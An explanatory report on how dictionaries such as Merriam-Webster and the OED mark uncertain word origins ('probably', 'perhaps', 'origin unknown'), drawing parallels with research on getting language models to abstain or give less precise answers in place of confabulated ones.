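# How dictionaries handle uncertain word origins, and what that teaches about training AI models to abstain

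## What an etymology is and what it means for a model to abstain

An etymology is an account of a word's origin and history. Most general English dictionaries include short etymologies, and their editors often have to write one when the evidence is thin or scholars disagree. For these cases, they have settled on fixed wordings, such as "probably", "perhaps" and "origin unknown", and tests for choosing between them.

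A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can likewise answer a factual question outright, hedge or decline. Models often give a specific wrong answer when declining would have served the user better, and researchers have been trying to train them not to. No published study appears to compare this research directly with how dictionaries handle uncertain origins, so any lesson from dictionaries for models is inferred from two separate literatures.

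### A word with a secure history and a word without one

Durkin (2009), in *The Oxford Guide to Etymology*, begins with the word "friar". Philip Durkin then led the editors who research etymologies for the *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED), the standard historical dictionary of English. He traces "friar" back first to Middle English (roughly 1150 to 1500), where its form was *frere*. By the usual sound changes, "friar" should now rhyme with "deer". Durkin finds the same oddity in the vowels of "briar" and "choir", so it looks like an uncommon sound change and gives no reason to doubt that "friar" comes from *frere*.

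English speakers had taken *frere* from the French used in England after the Norman Conquest. In Old French it was the everyday word for "brother" and also meant a member of a religious order. English speakers already had "brother" for the family sense and borrowed little more than the religious one, though the Middle English Dictionary's *frẹ̄r(e* entry has quotations from about 1300 in which *beau frere* is a polite "good friend". The Old French word developed from Latin *frater*, "brother", through regular sound changes. An intermediate form, *fradre*, survives in the Strasbourg Oaths of 842.

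A word's etymon is the earlier word it comes from, so Old French *frere* is the etymon of "friar". An attestation is a dated record of a word in use. The etymology of "friar" is secure because there are attestations at each stage and the changes between stages have parallels in other words. Merriam-Webster's *friar* entry fits the whole history into one line, and Durkin warns that this compressed style can make etymologies look like givens, when they are the "(often very tentative) results of extensive research".

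The history of "dog" stops much sooner. The Middle English form comes from late Old English *docga*, but scholars don't agree on where *docga* came from. According to *dog / hound* (2025), an article on the website Wordorigins, the word occurs four times in surviving Old English writing. Three of these are in place names, such as *doggene ford*, "dog's ford". The fourth is a gloss, a translation that a scribe added to a Latin text. The etymologist Anatoly Liberman explains in Oxford University Press' *I double dog dare you to reject my etymology* (2016) that the scribe wrote *docgena* for Latin *canum*, "of dogs", where a martyr insults his torturer's men. The ordinary Old English word for the animal was *hund*, now "hound". Other European languages have words like "dog", but these appear much later and seem to be loans from English, so etymologists have no secure relatives to compare.

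Scholars have proposed many origins for *dog*. In 1617 the dictionary-maker John Minsheu connected it with Greek *dakno*, "I bite", which Liberman calls a dead end. Piotr Gąsiorowski argued in *The Etymology of Old English docga* (2006) that it began as a pet name formed from *dox*, a colour adjective, just as *frocga*, "frog", exists alongside *frox*. The linguist Colin Gorrie, in Michigan Public's *Why the origin of the word 'dog' remains a mystery* (2025), mentions both *dox* and *dugan*, "to be of use". Liberman suspects a baby word that small children used for both toys and pets.

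Dictionary editors with much the same evidence have printed different etymologies for *dog*. Merriam-Webster traces the word to *docga* and stops there. The American Heritage Dictionary goes one step further, to *dox*, with a "perhaps". The OED entry, which the blog post *Pet Names* (2025) reproduces, has "Origin unknown" followed by a long note. According to the note, "dog" belongs with "frog", "hog", "pig" and "stag", a set of animal names that share an unexplained doubled *g* in Old English. These names may have started as pet names, and writers probably avoided them as too informal, which would explain why so few examples survive. The OED's editors know roughly when "dog" appears, what kind of word it was and which other words it resembles, but they print "origin unknown" because they don't know its etymon.

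Editors can also know that a proposed origin is wrong without having a better one. Durkin's example is the proposal that English "care" is related to Latin *cura*, which looks similar and also means "care". The connection is impossible because a *k* sound in the ancestor of the Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and others) does not correspond to a *k* sound in Latin. Durkin argues that this holds even if nobody can say where "care" does come from. Chance produces even closer matches. In Mbabaram, an Aboriginal language of Australia, the word for "dog" is *dog*, which is unrelated to the English word.

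### Two senses of "folk etymology"

Dictionary.com's entry for *folk etymology* lists two senses, which writers often confuse. In one, speakers gradually reshape a word until it resembles a more familiar one, as when "asparagus" became "sparrow-grass". The other is a popular but mistaken belief about where a word comes from. Merriam-Webster's *Where do new words come from?* uses only the first sense and gives the example of Late Latin *febrigugia*, "fever expeller", which English speakers turned into "feverfew".

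From here on, "folk etymology" means only the reshaping of a word, which is a real change that a good dictionary entry records. "False etymology" means a story about a word's origin that is wrong or unsupported by the evidence. One well-known false etymology derives "snob" from *s.nob.*, short for Latin *sine nobilitate*, "without nobility", which Oxford students from common families supposedly had to write beside their names. A folk etymology can also lead to a false one. Someone who looked at "feverfew" and decided that the plant's name meant "few fevers" would have built a false etymology on a word that folk etymology had reshaped.

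### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, given the text so far, and the software picks one and repeats the process. Those probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model to predict how a very large body of human writing continues. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the ways AI systems mislead people, notes that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. The two goals often lead to the same answer. After "The word friar comes from", the likely continuation is Latin *frater*, since so many reference works contain it. With an obscure word in place of *friar*, the model still computes probabilities, and "Old Norse" or "a dialect word for" may be rated likely simply because many etymologies look like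 that, producing a sentence as fluent as the one about *friar*.

The machine learning literature mostly calls the second kind of output hallucination. This report uses "confabulation", which is the better word for a fluent, specific answer that the model has made up. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese language model, gives an example. The prompt described Zhang Qian, a Han dynasty envoy, presenting the art of flight at court, and the model continued that the Emperor was greatly pleased.

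The same study tested whether models hedge more on unfamiliar topics. For English it used GPT-2, a small, old model without the later training that makes a text predictor a chat assistant. On ten familiar questions, with 30 samples each, 4.0% of the answers contained phrases such as "not sure" or "perhaps". On twenty unfamiliar questions, 3.7% did. Yet the model assigned measurably lower probability to the unfamiliar text, so the difference existed inside the model but did not show in its wording. The Classical Chinese model did produce humble formulas like "this foolish minister does not know", but on familiar topics, because court writers had used them as a courtesy. The study used few questions and weak models, but it shows that a model can learn expressions of ignorance as a matter of style.

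Larger and newer models have the same gap between internal state and output. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in Arabic and in English and sampled eight answers each time. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. For three of the models, they then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Given one known fact and one unknown fact on which all eight answers had failed, the classifier correctly identified the known one about 89% to 95% of the time.

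A model that acts on such a signal can abstain. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer. The plainest form is "I don't know." In one common design, the system abstains whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. A model that always abstained would never confabulate, but it would be useless. It would have the opposite fault, over-abstention, which means declining to answer when a correct or useful answer is available.

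### Unknown to the field and unknown to the model

"The origin of 'dog' is unknown" is a statement about scholarship, while "I don't know where 'dog' comes from" is a statement about the speaker's own knowledge. The first is true, though a newly found manuscript could refute it. The second would be just as true of a person who had never opened a dictionary. A listener who hears "I don't know where 'friar' comes from" should look it up, but a listener who hears "the origin of 'dog' is unknown" and looks it up will find theories and no settled answer.

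A model can get either statement wrong:

| Reply | Asked about "friar" | Asked about "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| A specific origin, as plain fact | Correct if it is Latin *frater* | Overconfident at best, since no proposal has general acceptance |
| "The origin is unknown" | False, because scholars have established it | Correct |
| "I don't know" | Accurate if the model lacks the answer, over-abstention if it has it | Accurate if the model lacks the scholarly verdict, over-abstention if it has it |

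The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction formally. It represents a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs. Knowledge is "model-specific unknown" when the set contains pairs but the model gives the right answer a probability below some threshold for every one of them. It is "model-agnostic unknown" when the set is empty because no human knows the answer either. "Friar" could be in the first category for a weak model, and the etymon of *docga* is in the second for every model. But the scheme leaves out the fact that "Where does 'dog' come from?" has a correct answer, which is that nobody has established it. This matters a great deal to a dictionary editor, and a model can lack that fact like any other.

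Asking several models and seeing whether they all fail doesn't help either. Aijaz and colleagues' facts all have answers in an encyclopedia, yet each model lacked between 67% and 93% of them, depending on the language. When at least one of two models from different developers lacked a fact, both lacked it 75% to 91% of the time. Shared failure of this kind points to thin training data and isn't evidence that the field has no answer. The words "I don't know" were also a poor guide. Llama-3.1 hedged on 51.5% of the facts it lacked when asked in Arabic and on 5.0% when asked in English.

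*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a faulty question from a gap in their own ability. For each of over 3,500 questions, the model must give an answer, label the question as the problem ("data uncertain"), or label its own ability as the problem ("model uncertain"). Each label gets a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the relevant cases the model caught with how often the label was right. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for spotting faulty questions and 29.0 for spotting its own gaps. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 78.2 and 66.6. In mathematics, the standard version of one large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for spotting its own limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning teaches a model to expect a solution, so that when it fails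 it labels the question as the problem, much as a lexicographer who didn't know the origin of "friar" might call it unknown.

This benchmark fits etymology only partly, because its "data uncertain" category covers ambiguous questions and problems with missing information, whereas "Where does 'dog' come from?" is a clear question with no established answer. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Still, many evaluations do not test for the distinction at all. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as an abstention if the model recognizes that the answer "is unknown or is out of scope of its knowledge", so a reply that nobody knows the answer gets the same mark as a reply that the model doesn't know it.

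### Repeated falsehoods and invented ones

When a model gives a false answer, it may have made the answer up or learned it from people. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training data. The belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis is an example, and the *sine nobilitate* story about "snob" would be another if a model repeated it. If a model made up an Old Norse ancestor for "dog", with a meaning and a century, that would be a confabulation, since no writer ever proposed it.

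The two errors differ in how they change with model size and in how easily they can be detected. *TruthfulQA* predicted that larger models would repeat more imitative falsehoods, because they fit their training text more closely and the falsehoods are in that text. Gaps in knowledge shrink with size, but slowly. Aijaz and colleagues found that a Gemma model had learned 12.9% of the Arabic facts, compared with 6.5% for a Gemma model with 2.6 times fewer parameters. A common detection method samples several answers to one question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. That should catch many confabulations, since the model has no learned answer to repeat, but a model that has learned the "snob" story will probably give it every time.

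When people have repeated a false etymology in writing, a researcher can find out when it first appeared and compare that date with the earliest records of the word. An invented etymology has no written history, so a search for it finds nothing. For an obscure word, that is only weak evidence that the etymology is false, because a search for the true one may also find nothing.

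## Merriam-Webster's rule for writing "origin unknown"

Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, explains in its online help pages that "origin unknown" usually means no theory about the word has enough evidence to go into a serious reference work, even with "probably" or "perhaps" in front. It seldom means that the etymologist has heard no theories.

The label therefore usually means that the editors have seen theories about the word's origin and rejected them. Merriam-Webster asks its etymologists to weigh evidence "conservatively but fairly", and it warns that many acronym stories, though popular with readers, are fanciful. Readers don't always understand the label this way. Zwicky (2015), in *Lexicographer, unchained*, quotes Kory Stamper, then a Merriam-Webster editor, on a reader who saw that the origin of "Nosy Parker" was unknown and wrote in to suggest a series of films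 starring Lionel Barrymore as the source.

Liberman (2008), in *On Hobos, Hautboys, and Other Beaus*, takes "origin uncertain" to mean that several conjectures exist and nobody can choose the best one, whereas "origin unknown" "leaves no hope whatsoever". Under Merriam-Webster's rule, however, a word with several weak conjectures gets "origin unknown".

Older dictionaries used "unknown" more loosely. The entry *Bigot* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) begins "Of unknown origin", but immediately adds "possibly akin to" Spanish *bigote*, "whisker", and another theory that connects the word with "Beguine". Under today's rule, the editors would have to either drop "unknown" because the whisker theory was plausible enough for a "possibly", or leave that theory out.

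### From a plain statement to "origin unknown"

The rule implies four levels, from most to least certain: an etymology with no qualifier, "probably", "perhaps" and "origin unknown". Merriam-Webster doesn't publish a test for each level, but its entries show roughly what evidence goes with each one.

Merriam-Webster's entry for *bigot* gives the etymology without a qualifier, as "French, hypocrite, bigot", and dates the English word to 1683. French has the same word with the same meaning, and English has borrowed heavily from French, so the borrowing needs little argument. The entry doesn't give an origin for the French word.

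Merriam-Webster says that "shyster", a word for a crooked lawyer, is "probably" from German *Scheisser*, literally "defecator". The resemblance alone would be weak evidence, since the German insult has nothing to do with lawyers and lacks the *t* of "shyster". But evidence from the time and place where the word appeared also supports the derivation. According to Popik, who has collected early examples, "shyster" first turned up in 1843 in *The Subterranean*, a New York publication by Mike Walsh, and became popular around the Tombs, the city's prison. The scholar Gerald Cohen worked out a possible route, which The Stranger retells. In his account, Walsh was attacking swindlers who took prisoners' money by posing as lawyers. One man who did know some law called his rivals "shisers", British criminal slang that goes back to German, and Walsh misheard it as "shiseters".

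This account explains the meaning, the place and the extra *t*. The mishearing is still a reconstruction, which may be why the editors keep the "probably". Cohen also investigated the best-known rival theory, that the word comes from a lawyer named Scheuster who annoyed a New York judge. In a mailing-list post, *"Shyster" does not derive from a lawyer named Scheuster*, he reports that considerable searching found no trace of such a man. Merriam-Webster leaves the story out, while the *shyster* entry in Green's Dictionary of Slang gives it as an alternative to the German word and refers readers to a fuller discussion elsewhere.

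There is much less evidence for "gadget". Merriam-Webster dates the word to 1886 and calls it "perhaps a sound-symbolic coinage", meaning that somebody may have made it up because its sound seemed to suit a small device. The only evidence the entry gives is that "fidget", "midget" and "idjit" end the same way. It cites no early user who explains the word and no older word that developed into it.

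Merriam-Webster's *Some Words from the World of Jazz* calls the musician's "gig" a word of unknown origin, without even a "perhaps". English has several other words spelled "gig", including one for something that whirls. The editors evidently don't think the shared spelling is enough to suggest a connection, although it would be easy to make up a link between whirling and a night's work in a dance band.

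The position of a hedge also matters. Merriam-Webster's *Etymology*, the publisher's guide to reading its entries, includes the history of "velocity". The entry traces the word through French to Latin *velox*, "quick", with no qualifier. It then adds that *velox* is "probably akin to" Latin *vegere*, "to enliven". A "probably" at the start of the entry would have cast doubt on the whole history, when only this last connection is uncertain.

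Online entries also have room to explain why an etymology is uncertain. In *The Definition of a Dictionary*, languagehat quotes a long note on "asshat" by Jim Rader, an etymologist at Merriam-Webster. Rader suggests that the current meaning may have come from an older expression about having one's head in the wrong place, from the word's similarity to "asshole", or from both. He ends by saying that "a more precise history will depend on the location of further attestations."

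### Answering as far as the evidence goes

Most words have a history of several steps, and the evidence may support only some of them. In Oxford University Press' *Intractable words* (2024), Liberman writes that when people ask where a word came from, the answer should be "How far do you want to go?" An entry that says only "origin unknown" can leave out a lot that is known. In a later post for Oxford University Press (2026), he describes "baffle" as unquestionably imitative, meaning that its sound suggested its meaning. The only detail that can't be reconstructed is whether English speakers already had the word or borrowed it.

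Merriam-Webster has several ways to give the part of an etymology it can support. One is an asterisk, which marks a word that the editors believe existed but that nobody has found in writing. They derive "battlement" from Anglo-French *\*bataillement*, which they derive in turn from *batailler*, "to fortify with battlements". The French verb and Middle English *batelment* are both recorded, so the missing noun falls between two known forms, and Merriam-Webster calls its existence highly probable.

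The editors also use the asterisk for wider gaps in the record. For "bore", a kind of wave, they assume a Middle English *\*bore* from Old Norse *bāra*, although the earliest English record dates from 1601. For "canvas" they give *\*cannabaceus*, "made of hemp", from Vulgar Latin, the everyday spoken Latin that writers didn't record. Linguists reconstruct such forms from their descendants in French, Spanish and other Romance languages and from related Latin words. The asterisk marks a form as unrecorded but doesn't show how strong the case for it is.

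When a word's history skips one or more steps, Merriam-Webster writes "ultimately from". "Trilobite" is "ultimately from" Greek *trilobos*, "three-lobed". "Howitzer" comes from Dutch *houwitser*, "ultimately from" Czech *houfnice*, a type of catapult. The phrase doesn't distinguish steps that the editors left out to save space from steps that nobody knows. The World Loanword Database, a collection of vocabularies from 41 languages, has a separate way to record unknown steps. According to its *Glossary*, contributors can enter an earlier source language and leave the immediate one blank, as they do for Indonesian words that clearly come from Arabic but probably not directly.

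When Merriam-Webster's editors can name a group of languages but not the source word, they give the group and a related word. They trace *banana* back through Spanish and Portuguese and then write "of African origin; akin to Wolof *banaana*". This means that the word came from some African language, that the editors can't tie it to a particular recorded word, and that the Wolof word is related to the unidentified source. They use the same formula for a Latin ancestor of "briar", "of Celtic origin; akin to Old Irish *froech*". "African" is a much vaguer label than "Celtic" because it covers several unrelated language families instead of one.

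Other dictionaries give the origin of *banana* with a different level of precision. The American Heritage Dictionary names Wolof, Mande and Fulani as the sources, with no qualifier. Dictionary.com lists similar words in West African languages but calls the "ultimate source and direction of borrowing uncertain".

The label "International Scientific Vocabulary" is for technical words such as "megawatt", which several languages share in nearly the same form. According to the guide, the technical literature is so large that tracing the origin of every such word isn't practical. The editors also don't want to imply, without positive evidence, that English speakers coined a word. A researcher with enough time might find the first "megawatt" in print, so other scholars may know its language of origin even if the editors don't.

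### What a blank etymology means

Merriam-Webster gives no etymology for "bookshelf" or "fireproof", because the editors expect readers to see what the words are made of. For many derivatives, they give an etymology only at the base word. "Equality" and "equalize" have no etymology beyond the one at "equal", although English speakers formed "equalize" themselves and borrowed "equality" from Latin by way of Anglo-French.

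A blank therefore normally means "self-evident", and the editors usually write "origin unknown" when they don't know a word's source. If they left both kinds of entry blank, a reader couldn't tell whether a word's origin was obvious or unknown. The guide gives one exception, for some ethnic names that have a blank because the editors couldn't supply an informative etymology. Nothing on the page distinguishes those blanks from the ordinary ones.

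An etymology that stops partway causes similar trouble. Merriam-Webster's history of "bigot" ends at French. The American Heritage Dictionary's continues to Old French, where the word also meant a Norman, and ends with "of unknown origin". Both entries are accurate, but only readers of the second learn that the word's earlier origin is unknown. Readers of Merriam-Webster could in principle work this out, because the dictionary's publisher promises in its guide to trace general vocabulary as far back as possible when the source language is Indo-European, a family that includes French. But the promise doesn't cover words from Malay or Arabic, or less general words such as "zloty".

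The older entries of the Oxford English Dictionary had the same weakness. In a comment on languagehat's *Revising OED Etymologies*, a reader called ktschwarz points out that these entries traced both "anthrax" and "techno-" only as far as Greek. The revised entries trace the Greek source of "techno-" to an Indo-European root, but list the Greek source of "anthrax" as being of unknown or uncertain origin. Readers of the older entries couldn't tell that the two words differed in this way.

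Anyone who turned a dictionary into training questions for a language model would run into these gaps. A program that converted every blank into "unknown" would teach the model that nobody knows where "bookshelf" comes from. Discarding every entry that stopped early would remove many of the examples in which "unknown" is the right answer. An explicit field for certainty would avoid both mistakes. *Deep encoding of etymological information in TEI* (2016), a proposal for making etymologies machine-readable, lists a way to express certainty among the features that researchers had asked for in all the earlier work it reviewed.

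### Less precise answers from language models

"Of African origin" is less precise than "from Wolof" but more likely to be right, and it is more useful than "origin unknown". Machine learning researchers have been looking for ways to get models to answer like this.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) puts precise answers, vague answers and abstentions on a single scale. It treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which the claim would be true. "Banana comes from Wolof" is true in few worlds, "banana comes from an African language" is true in more, and "I don't know" rules out none, so a vague answer is a "soft" abstention. The paper's system samples many answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common group, it adds similar groups one at a time and writes a claim broad enough to cover them all. A test on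 questions with known answers shows how broad the claims must be to keep errors below a chosen limit.

A less precise answer can be clearer than a hedged one. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, whereas "1879" shows that the answer is precise only to the year. They trained four open models to answer this way, using the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 well-known people. For each fact, they sampled 20 answers and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. If enough answers supported the same year but not the same day or month, the model learned to give the year. If no value at any level had enough support, it learned to say "I don't know".

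Their scoring puts numbers on the trade-off. An abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. A correct date scores

log(1000 / *w*) / log(1000 × 365),

where *w* is the length in years of the period that the answer covers. A full date therefore scores 1, a year about 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. "March 10, 1879" scores −1 for Albert Einstein, who was born on March 14, even though the year is right. A model that is sure of the year should add a day and month only if it has at least a 77% chance of getting them right, since below that the expected score falls under 0.54.

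The training worked best on the smaller models. Before training, Ministral 3 3B got 38% of its dates right. Shortening every answer to the year would have raised this to 75%, so many of its wrong dates contained a correct year. On a scale where a perfect set of full dates scores 100, the original answers averaged −24, the year-only answers 15 and the trained model's answers 30. Ellinger and Groh didn't separate how much of that gain came from choosing the right precision and how much from changes in what the model answered or when it abstained.

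Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four, did better under the simple year-only rule (30) than after training (16). Training also made it less likely to abstain. On new types of question, an automatic comparison rated the untrained Gemma's answer better in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of those the untrained version had abstained while the trained version gave a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that their agreement threshold may have encouraged this. They also warn that agreement among samples measures only how consistently a model repeats an answer, so a learned falsehood such as the "snob" story could pass the test.

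In longer texts, a system can apply the same idea claim by claim. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv replaced doubtful claims with more general ones instead of deleting them. Across five models, this gave a better balance between accuracy and retained information than seven other methods. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), Huang and colleagues report a smaller benefit for GPT-5.4. Deleting doubtful claims left 10,823 of 11,705 claims, while making them less specific where possible left 11,085. Just under 99% of the remaining claims were supported with either method.

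### How often "probably" turns out to be right

A set of labels is calibrated if each label has a known success rate, for example, if three out of four "probably" etymologies turn out to be right. Merriam-Webster uses "probably" for more likely etymologies than "perhaps", but no published study appears to have tested whether its labels are calibrated by measuring how often later research confirms or overturns the etymologies under each.

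The World Loanword Database does attach numbers to similar wording. "Clearly borrowed" counts as 1.00, "probably borrowed" as 0.75 and "perhaps borrowed" as 0.50, with two lower steps at 0.25 and 0. The project assigned these values to compute averages and didn't derive them from a record of past judgements. They concern only whether a word is a loan, an easier question than where it came from.

The nearest thing to an audit covers the dates of words' first known uses. *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary* (Williams, 2023) compared about 96,000 revised entries with their counterparts in the 1989 edition. In the early 2000s, the revisers moved a word's first date earlier 38% to 44% of the time, usually by less than fifty years. Merriam-Webster's editors have also been moving dates, and one of them mentions shifts of a couple of centuries in the *Word Matters Podcast*.

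A researcher could compare etymologies in the same way, by counting how many "perhaps" etymologies from 1989 later lost their qualifier and how many disappeared. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a later editor's opinion isn't proof and the words with new evidence aren't a random sample. Many of the other words may never have a known origin to check the "perhaps" against.

Comparing dictionaries gives only a rough check. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *gadget* also uses "perhaps", but for a different account, that the word began as glassblowers' jargon for a spring clip. Both accounts could be true, since a glassblower might have coined the word for its sound. Dictionary.com labels the word "origin uncertain" and compares it to French *gâchette*, the catch of a lock. For *shyster*, the American Heritage Dictionary agrees with Merriam-Webster on both the German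 source and the "probably". That agreement is weaker confirmation if both sets of editors relied on Cohen, whose research Merriam-Webster used in a 1989 book of word histories.

An etymology marked "perhaps" may have well under an even chance of being right. In *Can you trust your dictionary's etymologies?*, Barrett quotes an essay describing historical linguists as often "satisfied with the least improbable rather than the most probable solution". If there are four or five theories, the least improbable might have only a 30% chance of being right.

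"Origin unknown" can be wrong too, if somebody has published a good answer that the editors missed. Liberman calls Merriam-Webster's online etymologies "generous and reliable". But he believes that only the Oxford English Dictionary has a permanent group of etymologists, and that the consultants at other large dictionaries couldn't keep up with hundreds of articles in at least a dozen languages. He writes that every dictionary's editors missed one scholar's important notes on "caucus".

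## How the Oxford English Dictionary revises doubtful etymologies

James Murray, who edited the first parts of the OED in the 1880s, wrote that he always approached earlier scholars' etymology of a word "predisposed to find it wrong." He tested its weakest point first. If that point failed, he rejected the theory, and if it held, he tested the next. hellog's *語源学の開拓者としての OED* (2011), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, takes Murray's description of this method from an essay by Lynda Mugglestone.

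Ruling out etymologies works because each one usually depends on several claims. The sounds have to correspond, the meanings have to connect, and the word needs a plausible route between the two groups of speakers. One failure is enough to reject the etymology, as with the proposal that "care" is related to Latin *cura*. But this method only removes wrong answers, so an editor who applies it strictly will sometimes have no etymology left to print.

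Murray had good reason to be suspicious of earlier etymologies. He thought that etymology in England had begun only around 1850, and he wrote in 1906 that nobody should look for it in Samuel Johnson's dictionary, just as nobody would look for biology in eighteenth-century writers. Since the 1990s, the OED's editors have treated the first edition's etymologies with similar suspicion as they carry out the first complete revision of the dictionary, which was originally published between 1884 and 1928.

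### The policy for the third edition

*Root and Branch* (Durkin, 1999) sets out how the revisers planned to handle etymologies and illustrates the policy with draft entries, mostly from the letter M, where the revision began. The published wording may differ.

Under this policy, recorded forms come before reconstructed ones because the revisers wanted readers to notice the documented evidence first. Merriam-Webster's editors print asterisked forms such as *\*bataillement*, but the OED's editors planned to avoid them wherever possible and to describe them in words when they needed one. The asterisk is still in Oxford University Press's key to the dictionary's symbols, however. Durkin leaves detailed reconstruction to specialist works.

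The editors also check every foreign word they cite against the best dictionaries available, and date it where they can. The first edition's editors often had few such sources. For early modern French, they repeatedly relied on a single French–English dictionary of 1611. Today's editors have a 25-volume etymological dictionary of French and its dialects, the *Französisches etymologisches Wörterbuch*, and a dictionary of the French used in medieval England. For languages without good dictionaries, they ask specialists.

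Dates can still mislead because the OED dates an early quotation from the surviving manuscript wherever possible, while some foreign dictionaries use the year the author supposedly wrote the text. If a French poem survives only in a copy made a century later, its words may appear a century older than English words that were in use at the same time.

When scholars disagree, the editors may give a single theory only if they think it is better than its rivals and most scholars accept it. Otherwise, they give the most important theories and express their own opinion only with "possibly", "probably" or "perhaps". The OED thus includes more theories than Merriam-Webster, which leaves out weak ones and writes "origin unknown". The OED's editors seldom cite the scholars behind each theory because Durkin doubts that one or two references can represent a long debate fairly. In the draft entry for "meringue",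 he gives some possible relatives of the French word and refers readers to a French dictionary for the other theories.

Finally, an entry that overturns an old etymology should contain enough evidence for readers to assess the new argument. This takes space, which the printed dictionary didn't have. *Tracking the history of words* (Durkin, 2022) compares two versions of the entry for "general", whose etymology grew from 125 heavily abbreviated words in 1898 to over a thousand now. A short summary comes first, so a reader who only wants the answer can stop there. Durkin says the rest is included because many English words have no other detailed etymology anywhere.

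### Morel, mafioso and marmalade

The OED's first edition suggested a Germanic origin for "morel", the mushroom. Modern German has an obvious relative, *Morchel*, which has the same meaning and goes back to Old High German *morhila*. The weak point is that *morhila* is recorded in Old High German only as a word for a carrot or parsnip. The mushroom sense first appears in Middle High German, the next stage of the language.

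In his draft, Durkin derives "morel" from Middle French *morille*, which he says is "probably" from an unrecorded Latin diminutive of a word for "Moor", because the mushroom is dark. He suggests that German speakers may have confused their word for "carrot" with this similar-sounding Latin word. Merriam-Webster's *Morel* entry gives much the same account, also with "probably", but prints the unrecorded Latin word as *\*mauricula*.

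The case for this etymology isn't overwhelming. The revisers prefer an unattested Latin word to an attested German one. The dates alone would favour German, since the draft first dates *morille* to the sixteenth century, but Durkin relies instead on the fuller data and analysis in the newer French dictionaries. He writes only that the Germanic theory now looks "much less attractive", and calls the relationship between the French and German words "unclear and disputed". He also gives the German forms and their meanings, which a reader could use to argue for the old theory.

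The editors had no general preference for Latin origins over Germanic ones. For "march", meaning to walk in step, the first edition gave only one theory, that the French verb it comes from goes back to a Latin word for "hammer" through the sense "trample". In the draft revision, Durkin calls the French verb's etymology obscure, moves the hammer theory to second place and describes an origin in a Germanic verb related to English "mark" as "perhaps most likely".

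The recent history of "mafioso" is secure, but its earlier origin is doubtful. English speakers took the word from Italian, and Italian speakers had reshaped it from *mafiuso*, which appears in an 1862 work by G. Rizzotto and comes from Sicilian *mafiusu*. For the Sicilian word, Durkin writes "further etymology uncertain and disputed", but he still suggests that it is "possibly" a blend of *marfusu*, "scoundrel", and *marfiuni*, "cheat". *Marfusu* comes from Spanish *marfuz*, "renegade", which is "probably" from an Arabic word based on a verb meaning "reject".

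The "probably" applies only to the link between the Spanish and Arabic words, and the Arabic word matters only if the blend theory, which is marked "possibly", is right. If "possibly" meant a 40% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, the whole route from Arabic to "mafioso" would have a 30% chance of being right (0.40 × 0.75). Anyone who shortened the entry would have to keep both hedges, which a careless reader could drop by reading the entry as "mafioso comes from Arabic".

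For "myrrh", Durkin lists three theories about the Greek word and warns, "None of these etymologies can be asserted with confidence." He still puts a Semitic source first and marks it "probably". The warning keeps readers from treating the first theory as settled because it heads the list.

The dictionary derives "marmalade" from Portuguese, but the earliest English example that the editors had found, from 1480, is older than the earliest known example of the Portuguese word. The derivation therefore appears to fail Murray's test, because English can't borrow a word before it exists.

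Durkin keeps the Portuguese origin and adds a note about the dates. The word appears in English about sixty years before it appears in any of the other languages listed: French (*marmeline*, 1541), Spanish (1570), Italian (1573), German (1597) and Dutch (1599). According to the note, close trade between England and Portugal in the Middle Ages "may account for" such an early borrowing. The Portuguese word also has an obvious base in *marmelo*, "quince", while nothing in English would explain it.

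The explanation reasonably assumes that some Portuguese speaker used the word before 1480 without leaving a record that the editors could find. In his 2022 lecture, Durkin describes a first record as usually "only the tiniest glimpse" of how much people were using a word. But he doesn't attribute every gap to lost evidence. The OED's editors have found no example of "appley", meaning "resembling apples", between the early fifteenth century and 1854. He thinks different speakers probably coined it independently, since anyone can add *-y* to "apple". Speakers are unlikely to have coined "marmalade" independently in the same way.

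The note is important because an editor could defend almost any theory by appealing to lost records. Readers can see from it that the date is awkward, and they can check the explanation against what historians know about trade. An earlier Portuguese example would remove the problem.

The draft for "marabou" has a similar but smaller problem. English writers used the word for the stork's feathers a year before the first known use of the French word for the bird. Durkin thinks this is probably because merchants often bring in an animal's products before anyone has seen the animal. He hedges only this explanation of the dates, and writes that there is "no doubt" that the word came through French.

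### Ocean and other words with partial answers

The OED's editors revised the etymology of "ocean" in the same way as that of "anthrax". The old etymology went back only as far as Greek. According to ktschwarz's comment on languagehat, the new one adds that the Greek word's origin is unknown or uncertain. "Geo-" and "narcosis" now have similar wording.

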